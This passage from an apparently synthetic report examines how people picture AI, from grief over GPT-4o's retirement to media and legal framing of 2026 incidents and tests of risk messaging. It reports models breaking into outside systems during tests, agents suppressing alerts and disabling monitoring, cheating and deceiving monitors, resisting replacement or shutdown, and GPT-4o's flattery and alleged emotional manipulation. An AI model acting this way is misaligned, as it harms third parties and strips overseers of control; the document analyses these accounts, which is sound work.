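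Others were angry that nobody had asked them. In 31 of the posts Lai studied, people used words such as "forced", and about half of those posts also talked about rights, choice or consent, compared with about 15% of the rest. Lai concluded that losing the choice had turned private complaints into a protest about rights. The number of posts is small, but Wu found a similar pattern in a larger collection. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that called for access to GPT-4o.

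Most protesters apparently wanted the model to stay on for their own sake rather than the model's. Only 12% of the posts with demands fell into Wu's category of rights and welfare, which covers users' rights as well as the moral status of AI.

These studies are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post under #keep4o. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them. Wu's sorting of posts is also uncertain. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, for the main coding, and has so far published checks only of the coding for reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder.

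Naito attributes the gap between Japanese and English posts to culture and suggests that Japanese users more readily describe such a change as losing a partner. The posts were few and nearly all from one network, so the difference may partly reflect who was posting there.

### Mourning "just lines of code"

People can grieve for a chatbot without believing it was alive. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied posts in five Reddit communities about the end of relationships with chatbots. The paper opens with a man who deleted an app because he was neglecting his family for one of its characters, a female knight. He wrote, "I know she was just lines of code," but said he felt broken.

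The people who described their companions in the most human terms also tended to express the most intense grief. Those who thought a change was reversible often got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves found the change easier to accept. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its users held digital funerals. Another companion app, Replika, removed erotic roleplay that year. Some users called their companions "lobotomized" and felt the change of personality as a loss much like a shutdown, although the app was still running.

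People combine these pictures when they describe AI in their own words. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) includes open-ended replies to a 2026 survey that asked people whether they considered AI a friend. Many insisted that it was not, calling it "a search engine on steroids" or "just a tool". One person said it had "no real thoughts or feelings" but relied on it for company because of an isolated life. Another called it just a tool and, in the same answer, wrote, "It is my companion but I wouldn't say 'friend'."

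A few replies came closer to describing AI as a creature. One person thought it best "to stay on its good side and be kind to it". Another called AI a tool that "wants to be more" because it learns from humans, most of whom don't want to be tools. The answers were published without percentages, so it is unclear how common any of these views is. But they show that someone who calls AI "just a tool" may have considered it as a friend and rejected the idea, and may still be upset when the tool is withdrawn.

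Surveys offer a better estimate of how many people think AI can feel. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports that in 2023, one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. Legal rights for sentient AI were supported by 38%, and a ban on sentient AI by 69%. Someone could support both, for instance because they think it is wrong to create a being that people might later need to switch off. The survey was conducted a year before GPT-4o's release, so affection for that model cannot explain these answers.

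### Five minutes about companions

Messages about AI can influence such beliefs. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with Americans without a background in computing, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026). Three groups each watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group watched no video. The videos had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. In the middle part, the machine video described how the models generate text, the tool video described what they are useful for, and the companion video described how they might be social partners with intentions of their own.

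The 470 participants then rated the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. Chen and colleagues got the same result nine months later with 604 people. The machine and tool videos affected some other attitudes, such as trust, but did not change beliefs about mental capacities.

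Hou and colleagues found no such clear effect from humanlike wording, but the companion video went beyond wording by claiming that language models could have intentions.

The listed capacities included having intentions, which fits the agent picture, and feeling tired, which fits the creature picture. A message about companionship may therefore lead people to expect an AI system to act for itself and encourage them to pity it. The tool video did not have the opposite effect, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as tools. Nobody in either study had to decide whether to switch anything off.

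### Anthropic's promises to retired models

Companies can also respond to these feelings by changing how they retire models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly or used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

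Anthropic's announcement, *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, gave four reasons for the commitments. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have morally relevant preferences or experiences, though Anthropic called this speculative. The fourth reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had argued against being replaced, and had behaved badly to avoid it when they were given no acceptable alternative.

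These reasons appeal to different audiences. A person who thinks of AI as a tool can accept the arguments about users and research. Concern for a model's experiences makes sense only to someone who thinks the creature picture might be true. The safety argument depends only on the agent picture, since a system that expects shutdown to do less harm to its goals has less reason to prevent it.

Palisade's tests give the safety argument some support, since models resisted more when the shutdown would be permanent. However, a stored model does no work, so if a system resists shutdown in order to finish a task, a promise to keep its weights will not remove that reason.

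Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026, but 量子位 reports that paying users could still choose it. In its interview, the model said it wanted to keep writing, and a few weeks later Anthropic gave it a blog. Interviews and a blog make a retired model look more like a retired person, which could strengthen the picture of AI as a creature for readers who never see the company's caveats.

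### Is the concern misplaced?

One can argue that GPT-4o's warmth is poor evidence of an inner life, because companies train models to please. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model praise almost anything users told it, including dangerous decisions. Families began suing OpenAI that August, and seven lawsuits filed in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated people's emotions over long conversations. On this view, the users who most wanted to keep the model may have been the ones it was harming. One OpenAI employee wrote, "I hope it dies soon", and called it "an insufficiently aligned model".

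Attachment could also make a dangerous system harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who considers it a safety problem when a model tuned to people's emotions leads them to oppose its retirement. Naito argues that companies have only a limited time to change a model before users' attachment makes changes difficult. A system's popularity would then protect it even if it had no goal of staying on. GPT-4o's return shows that this can happen, at least when the company sees no emergency. The protests kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, but the company removed it in February.

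Users' distress at losing GPT-4o was real whether or not the model could feel anything, and OpenAI admitted that it had removed the model too abruptly. Lai argues that companies that encourage people to treat a product as a companion take on a duty to plan for its end, for example by offering archives or continued access to old models. Platformer recommends at least several months' notice, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception would let a company stop a dangerous model at once while still giving users notice of ordinary retirements.

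Concern for the model itself is harder to justify, because nobody has shown that GPT-4o could suffer. But storing its weights would cost little compared with running it, and would let people restore the model if they changed their minds. That makes switching off a system less risky when people are unsure whether it is dangerous or whether it can feel.

In July 2026, a coalition of GPT-4o supporters led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete it. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4o's risks in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy as low. Those ratings do not cover emotional dependence, the problem at the centre of the lawsuits. Publication would also be very hard to undo, because OpenAI could not switch off copies held by other people.

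## How the AI incidents of 2026 were described by companies, officials and reporters

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. Some of the words that companies, officials and reporters used to describe these incidents suggested faulty equipment, while others suggested a system making its own decisions. The wording also affected who seemed to be to blame.

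### Tool or coworker, 2018 to 2024

The disagreement is older than the incidents. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people made sense of AI, using 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts from 2018 to April 2023. They used software to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflected its meaning and to search for recurring topics, then labelled each topic by looking at the words closest to it. The "Humanlikeness" topic, for example, included "lifelike", "avatar" and "boyfriend".

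They also interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice, with 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviewees had worked in the field for an average of nine years, so their answers don't show how the general public talks about AI. The interviewer raised topics the software had found, but let people add their own.

One of the main debates was about what AI is, and opinions ranged from "a passive tool" to a humanlike "digital mind". An interviewee called Sergio dismissed the word "coworker" as marketing and said, "to me, it's still a tool". Another, Raymond, called one chatbot "an early proto-entity". Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI company, thought advanced systems would be so unlike people that they probably wouldn't have "any overarching goal".

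Anthis and colleagues point out that researchers distinguish several roles for AI and several kinds of autonomy, but that most of the talk they studied reduced these to a single scale from tool to coworker. On this scale, a system that acts more independently also seems more human. This leaves little room for the picture of AI as an agent, which need not resemble a person.

The professionals also struggled to say who was responsible for AI's harms. Simon said people had built AI systems in so many layers that nobody had "full accountability". In his example, Paul blamed "the person who gave the order", but in the incidents of 2026 the models did things nobody had ordered.

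### How OpenAI and Anthropic explained themselves

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test, "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". This description comes close to defining the agent picture, since it includes a goal and unexpected means but no feelings. OpenAI also said it had deliberately left some of its usual safeguards off for the test.

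A month later, OpenAI said more about its own part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the break-in a "warning shot" and said that, without proper safeguards, AI agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It admitted that staff had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, that weaknesses in the company's response had contributed, and that the incident "should never have occurred". Some of the wording is closer to the creature picture. For example, it says one agent "forgot its initial qualms", which suggests that the agent had a conscience.

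Anthropic changed its explanation more than OpenAI did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, attributed the incidents to a "misconfiguration". Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access when they did. The report called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and alignment means that a model behaves as its makers intend. This first account fits the assistant picture because it presents the models as following instructions with the wrong information. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

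In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic blamed both "a failure of operational security" and two alignment issues, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. In September, Anthropic described the models' problems as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

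New evidence prompted the change. Researchers had rerun parts of the tests with altered information, and clearer signs that the outside systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had found it reassuring that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target, but in most of the reruns that model carried on.

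The assistant picture still explained one case fairly well. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. In the 2025 shutdown tests, clearer instructions also changed some models' behaviour more than others'.

Anthropic used "recklessness" to mean that a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. The word can make it sound as if the model is to blame, but the company also wrote that the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as planned. A company's training can lead a model to behave badly, and that behavior can do damage because of how the company or its partners set up the test.

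In these accounts, the companies had more trouble noticing the behaviour than stopping it. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble, and OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July, the day a security alert led it to investigate. By then, some of the activity had been going on for weeks. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

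### "Rogue" models and foreseeable harm

Reporters soon used the word "rogue", which was not in OpenAI's first statement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) appeared the day after that statement and also described systems that "break out" of a testing environment. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) called the question of responsibility legally untested. The word "rogue" draws attention to the machine, and it could suggest either a dangerous animal or a disloyal employee, since people also speak of rogue elephants and rogue traders.

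Others used the phrase "warning shot" before OpenAI did. The security company Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) used it in July and asked what happens when agents behave "less like a tool". Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) also used it, and called the break-in an "accidental hack". A warning shot is meant to warn somebody and misses on purpose, but here nobody intended a warning and the models did break into Hugging Face. The phrase directs attention to future dangers and leaves open who was to blame for this break-in.

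After OpenAI published its technical report, coverage focused more on the company's own failings. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" that its models were "breaking out". Axios still describes the models as acting for themselves, but attributes the main failure to OpenAI.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the same approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him accusing the company of developing "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.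 *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (AFP, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had worked "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary".

The same word could describe a model or its maker. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, used "recklessness" in the headline for OpenAI's alleged conduct, whereas Anthropic had used the word for its own models. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) wrote that OpenAI's agents "went rogue", but in a sentence about the company endangering the public.

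The table sorts the main expressions by the picture of AI they suggest and who they imply is responsible. The "maker" is the company that trained the model, and the "operator" is whoever set it to work. In these tests, the maker was often also the operator.

| Wording | Used by | Nearest picture | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hyperfocused" | AI company | Agent | Machine |
| "Rogue", "break out" | Reporters | Agent or creature | Machine, unless the rest of the sentence blames the company |
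| "Accidental hack" | Reporters | Tool or assistant | Nobody in particular |
| "Misconfiguration" | AI company | Assistant | Operator |
| "Warning shot" | AI company, security firm, reporters | None by itself | Nobody in particular |
| "Recklessness" | AI company, about its models | Agent | Machine, and indirectly the maker that trained it |
| "Without the safeguards and monitoring" | Attorney general | Agent | Maker and operator |

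According to Smalley, the lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Loss of control" here covers more than cases where people can no longer stop a system. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in acted without OpenAI's knowledge or permission, but staff could halt the tests once they understood what was happening. A reader who takes the phrase literally might think OpenAI had tried and failed to shut down its agents more than 80 times.

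The lawsuit raises one concern that relates more directly to shutdown. Boone reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's discovery that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which might keep staff from learning that they needed to stop anything.

### Two Microsoft texts that assume an agent

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep humans in "meaningful control" and to guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, presented it as a constitution of sorts, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). The code bans certain actions, and *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI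 development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company asked for comments on it.

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if they can finish it only by working around the rules. The code therefore puts obeying people ahead of finishing the task. A requirement to accept shutdown makes sense only for something that could do otherwise, so the code assumes that AI is an agent rather than a simple tool.

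A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, started by assuming that a model might not follow its rules. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argued that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful insiders, who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He wrote that this was not because models are "necessarily malicious", and he set aside the question of how to make them well behaved.

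He said companies should limit what a model can reach, record what it does and have somebody else check its work. These proposals resemble the controls on employees with access to money or secrets. He said the controls must sit outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them. He compared containment to an "emergency brake" and said that an authorised person should always be able to shut a model down during a task.

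This comparison gives people a familiar way to think about a dependable off switch. A bank can trust its cashiers and still lock the vault, and people understand why without thinking that any cashier is evil. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella repeated the comparison in Sydney in November, and adds that even a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on a bank's treasury account.

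The comparison can also mislead people into imagining that a model has an employee's motives, such as greed or a grudge. Unlike an employee, a model also doesn't face dismissal or prosecution. In his essay, Nadella dealt with part of this problem by insisting that companies "can't outsource responsibility" for what AI does for them, whatever assurances the model's maker has given.

Other descriptions of the same duty still use the word "tool". In September, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, warned companies about "rogue" AI. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, summarised the message as saying that human operators, "not the tools", were accountable. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, wrote that the agency's position made companies liable for "the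 actions of autonomous agents". Both summaries put responsibility on people, although the first fits the picture of AI as a tool and the second fits the picture of AI as an agent.

### Does agent language let companies escape blame?

Several critics argued that blaming AI models for incidents shifts responsibility away from the companies that make them. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argued that the word "rogue" lets companies like OpenAI "off the hook". The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) complained that the industry tends to blame its models for working within limits that staff had set. If the public pictures a model as an escaped villain, it may forget to ask who set the model's limits.

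The choice of words might matter in court. Zweifel-Keegan notes that criminal hacking laws may be narrower than consumer protection law. If a charge depended on what a person intended, a company could argue in its defence that "no human directed" the action. OpenAI said California's lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI company had identified, a response that also spreads responsibility more widely.

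Columbia Journalism Review's *AI can’t really “go rogue”* illustrates its argument with a story about a child on holiday. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, found that a young relative had already connected an iPad to the hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier trip how such passwords work. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The column also quotes the Associated Press, which tells journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and advises them to explain what a system does and who built it.

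But the child had a goal and reached it in a way that surprised the adults, as the agent picture describes. The story is a good argument against melodrama, but not against the idea that a system can find its own way to reach a goal. Adults are still responsible for children who do this, and they need to supervise more resourceful children more carefully.

Higgins goes further, saying that AI cannot "take independent actions" and that crediting it with agency turns it into "a sentient being made of code". This treats autonomy and sentience as the same thing, as many participants did in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues. Higgins was writing about later incidents, in which the agents did not appear to be restricted. In the Hugging Face case, however, OpenAI said its models had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet.

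An AI agent can act independently and its maker can still be responsible for what it does. Trent (2026) explains in *Don't Blame the Bot* that programmers used to give software both a goal and a method, but often give an AI agent only the goal. He still rejects "The bot did it" as an excuse, because people created the conditions for whatever the agent did. California reasons similarly in its lawsuit, citing models that cheat and deceive as evidence that OpenAI should have been more careful.

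Calling AI a tool also gives people excuses. In discussions with Anthis and colleagues about AI's harms, professionals most often blamed the data. One of them, Paul, insisted that an AI system could give biased results but that "the AI didn't do that". A company can also blame whoever used the tool. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, objected two years earlier when the agency penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He warned against punishing a developer for making a tool with many purposes that other people might misuse. Blaming the user wouldn't work for OpenAI's tests, which involved no outside user.

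Some experimental evidence also counts against the objection. Hou and colleagues asked readers about responsibility for harm, and their results suggested that humanlike wording had no effect on the answers. But the articles in the study were about how AI works, not about a break-in at a named company, so wording could still affect how people judge a real incident.

The objection is most convincing for headlines that mention a rogue AI and nobody else. Adding the company's name would fix much of the problem. In November, the Associated Press's own report by Boone described an incident in which OpenAI's "artificial intelligence system hacked into another company on its own". Readers learn that the system acted independently and that it was OpenAI's, without any suggestion that it thinks or feels.

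### Did the incidents change public opinion?

The polls on control described earlier can't show whether concern rose or fell after the incidents became public. The off-switch poll came before that, in June 2026, and the poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders came afterwards, in October, but the two used different questions and surveyed different populations.

Support for an off switch is also a poor way to detect a change in opinion, because it already stood at 86% in June. Even if everyone who was unsure then had since come to agree, support would have risen only to about 95%. The belief that AI can already resist shutdown had more room to grow, since fewer than half of adults held it in 2025. Pollsters could ask about that belief again. The 2026 incidents mainly involved AI systems breaking in somewhere, not refusing to stop, so a large increase might mean that people had drawn a conclusion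 about shutdown from a different kind of misbehaviour.

Repeating a question would still not show what had caused any change. By October, people had also heard about companies pausing some of their training, and many had spent several more months using AI themselves. A survey already under way when OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July would provide better evidence, because researchers could compare people who answered just before the news with those who answered just after. The Rutgers survey on leaving decisions to AI took place that month. If enough people answered before and after the announcement, its data might show whether the first reports had any immediate effect.

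## Which warnings persuade, and what the tests leave out

Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI have tested which warnings make people worried or willing to act. Warnings about jobs, children or the environment have generally done better than ones about human extinction. But a warning can frighten people or persuade them to sign a petition without helping them understand why an AI system might resist shutdown.

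### Eighteen competing messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Its four authors work for the agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. The authors believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want the public to demand regulation.

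The researchers wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample. The simplest way to score a message is to take the percentage of its appearances in which people chose it as most compelling and subtract the percentage in which they chose it as least compelling. If those figures were 30% and 20%, for example, the score would be +10.

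| Theme | Average result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 or over with adult children |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | The same group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low, but about zero without one unpopular message | People aged 35 to 44 |
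| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults, although the paper's summary says it did worst "across all demographics".

The method also produces only relative scores. Someone who found all four messages in a set alarming still had to call one of them the least compelling. The test therefore shows that people found other warnings more compelling than those about extinction, but not that the extinction warnings had no effect. Participants also did not have to act on any message. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the theme with the highest score may not be the best at getting people to campaign.

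Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction warnings do badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that no experiment has shown that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion, but they explain this apparent exception by noting that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, a real incident should make a warning about AI easier to believe.

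### A real incident and other tests

Engagious found some support for this in the summer of 2026. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the later risks as fearmongering.

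Engagious credits the incident with the change, but it had also rewritten other parts of the script. In the August version, it called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying that AI made people dumber, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood. Engagious names no client, but it presents the results as a guide to winning support for safety rules.

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a larger test. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI in March 2026, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These are probably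 relative scores, not percentages of people, since the top score is exactly 100. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, which may partly explain the difference. Timing could matter as well. Fortune (2026) argues that when Hinton left Google in 2023, his warning "had to work entirely on its own persuasive merits" because there was no public backlash to build on. By March 2026, most Americans opposed data centres.

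Extinction warnings have persuaded some audiences. According to the same forum post, the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on existential risk that included a two-sided discussion. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend, and half of them had already put the risk at 50% or more.

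The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were turning to social media videos after years of concentrating on elite institutions. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that may help them choose stories. All the stories tested made the 1,794 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia more concerned, but stories about an identifiable victim had a larger effect than stories that gave statistics. Participants also rated the stories about a victim as more vivid.

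### Fear without understanding

These tests measured concern, support or willingness to act, so they cannot distinguish someone who understands how a goal could lead a system to resist shutdown from someone who thinks the machine has come alive. After hearing about the Hugging Face break-in, participants in the Engagious tests mentioned films such as *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks and other machines come to life and kill people. The script may have convinced them that AI is dangerous while leaving intact, or even strengthening, their picture of it as a creature. A vivid story about shutdown could easily do the same, since the most moving version probably has the machine begging for its life.

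Agreement that people could "lose control" of AI is also ambiguous. Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' focus group participants saw AI as part of a wider loss of control, but the published quotations are about exploited workers and rich "tech bros". A canvasser who hears a voter agree that "we could lose control of AI" can't tell whether the voter is thinking of machines or companies that nobody can stop.

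The test that came closest to explaining shutdown resistance was a small pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement to slow AI development. In conversation, he often heard the objection that AI is "just a machine" without desires, and he found that a short explanation of how goals produce subgoals worked well. He then gave 100 people one of four short texts. The text on goals, which used a thermostat as its first example of an agent, said that a system facing shutdown would try to prevent it, "not because it wants to live", but to complete its task.

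This text raised concern the least, with an average score of 1.24, while a story about gradually losing control of AI scored 1.88. The differences among the four texts were not statistically significant. Wilson also had no comparison group, recruited 20 of the participants from his friends and family, and asked people to judge how much the text had changed their views. He did not ask whether they had understood it, so this text may have taught them the most about shutdown without the pilot detecting it.

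One objection is that campaigners don't need the public to understand shutdown. The AI Policy Institute found that majorities of 59% to 78% supported federal oversight of AI across eight framings. Trippenbach and colleagues expect pressure over everyday harms to produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help with catastrophic risks. They quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that "lots of people don't really have world models" and believe what their friends believe.

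This may help get a law passed, but the public also has to judge whether the law is good. Someone who thinks only a living machine would resist shutdown might accept a software command as a guaranteed off switch because the company says its AI isn't conscious. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that campaigns about everyday harms could stall at measures such as age limits on chatbots, and an age limit doesn't help anyone stop an agent. Aaronson's remark is also hard to reconcile with the case of Bill, whose detailed but mistaken theory of his thermostat guided how he used the dial.

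### The mental models approach

*Risk Communication* (Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, 2002) sets out a method for finding and correcting such theories. One of its best-known applications concerned radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Some people reasoned from what they knew of nuclear waste that radon would contaminate a house permanently. It actually decays within days, so the problem largely goes away once somebody stops more gas from getting in. A warning that said only that radon causes cancer would have frightened these people and left them thinking they could do nothing about it.

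The method has five steps, which researchers could apply to shutdown as follows.

1. Map what experts know, in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Here, the arrows would run from training and instructions to a system's behaviour, and from there to whether the system stops, which also depends on the switch and the people watching. The diagram would not need a box for feelings. Experts disagree about how often systems would resist outside tests, so it should mark that part as uncertain.
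2. Interview 20 or 30 lay people, starting with an open request such as "Tell me what happens when somebody switches an AI system off". The interviewer follows up what people say without suggesting new ideas, because questions can create a theory, as they did with Bill.
3. Survey a larger sample to find out how common each belief is. The statements should use the interviewees' own words, for example "It can only do what somebody typed in".
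4. Write for the gaps between the diagram and the survey, concentrating on mistakes that would affect a decision. Most people already know that AI is software, but fewer may know that training can produce behaviour nobody planned.
5. Test the draft on new readers, correct whatever they misunderstand, and test it again.

Nobody appears to have taken shutdown resistance through all five steps.

### Four sample explanations

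Each draft below starts with something true in the reader's picture of AI and adds what that picture leaves out. The drafts draw on the shutdown tests of 2025 and 2026. They are illustrations, written without the interviews in step 2, and nobody has tested them on readers.

| Reader's picture | Sample explanation |
|---|---|
| Tool | "It's software, and it doesn't need feelings to cause trouble. Companies train AI to finish tasks, and it can pick up habits that nobody programmed. In tests, some systems interfered when they were about to be switched off. That's why the switch should be somewhere the system can't reach." |
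| Assistant | "Sometimes the system has misunderstood, and clearer orders help a lot. In one set of tests they solved the problem completely. In another, some systems still resisted after a clear order. So give clear orders, but have a way to stop the system that doesn't rely on its cooperation." |
| Agent | "A system with a goal may treat being switched off as an obstacle. But this isn't inevitable. Some systems resist far less than others, and training and instructions both make a difference." |
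| Creature | "A chess program protects its king without being afraid. In the same way, an AI system can act to stay on because stopping would interrupt its task. In one set of tests, the systems always stopped when the order came after the task was finished." |

After reading, people could answer the question "Must an AI want to live in order to resist being switched off?" The correct answer is no. This question tests for the main mistake in the creature picture, but about half of those who guess would get it right, and readers of the last draft could do so by repeating what they had just read.

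A second question should therefore describe a new case, such as a system that blocks an order to stop when it is halfway through booking deliveries, and ask for the most likely reason. A third could ask whether every AI system would resist, to identify readers who apply the warning too broadly. Asking separately how concerned readers are would show whether a draft had improved understanding, raised fear or done both.

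### How many people the test needs

Suppose that 50% of people who read nothing answer the main question correctly, and researchers want to detect a rise to 60% among people who read an explanation. They would usually test at the 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The usual formula is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

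Here, p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.60, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% level and 80% power. The first part comes to about 7.85. The part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, which gives 49 when divided by 0.10², or 0.01. Multiplying 7.85 by 49 gives about 385 people per group.

| Rise in correct answers | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
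| 50% to 70% | 91 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With 25 people per group, as in Wilson's pilot, a study would detect a rise from 50% to 60% only about one time in nine.

Testing all four drafts against a group that read nothing would take five groups, or 1,925 people. To allow for chance results across the four comparisons, a common correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 1.25%. The test would then need 547 people per group, or 2,735 in all.

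Testing each draft only on the readers it was written for would be much harder. At most about 7% of the answers that Cheng and colleagues collected fitted the creature picture, so researchers might have to screen about 11,000 people to fill two groups of 385. It would be easier to assign the drafts at random and check afterwards whether each one worked better for people with a particular picture, though a study of this size could detect only large differences.

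### How a message can misfire

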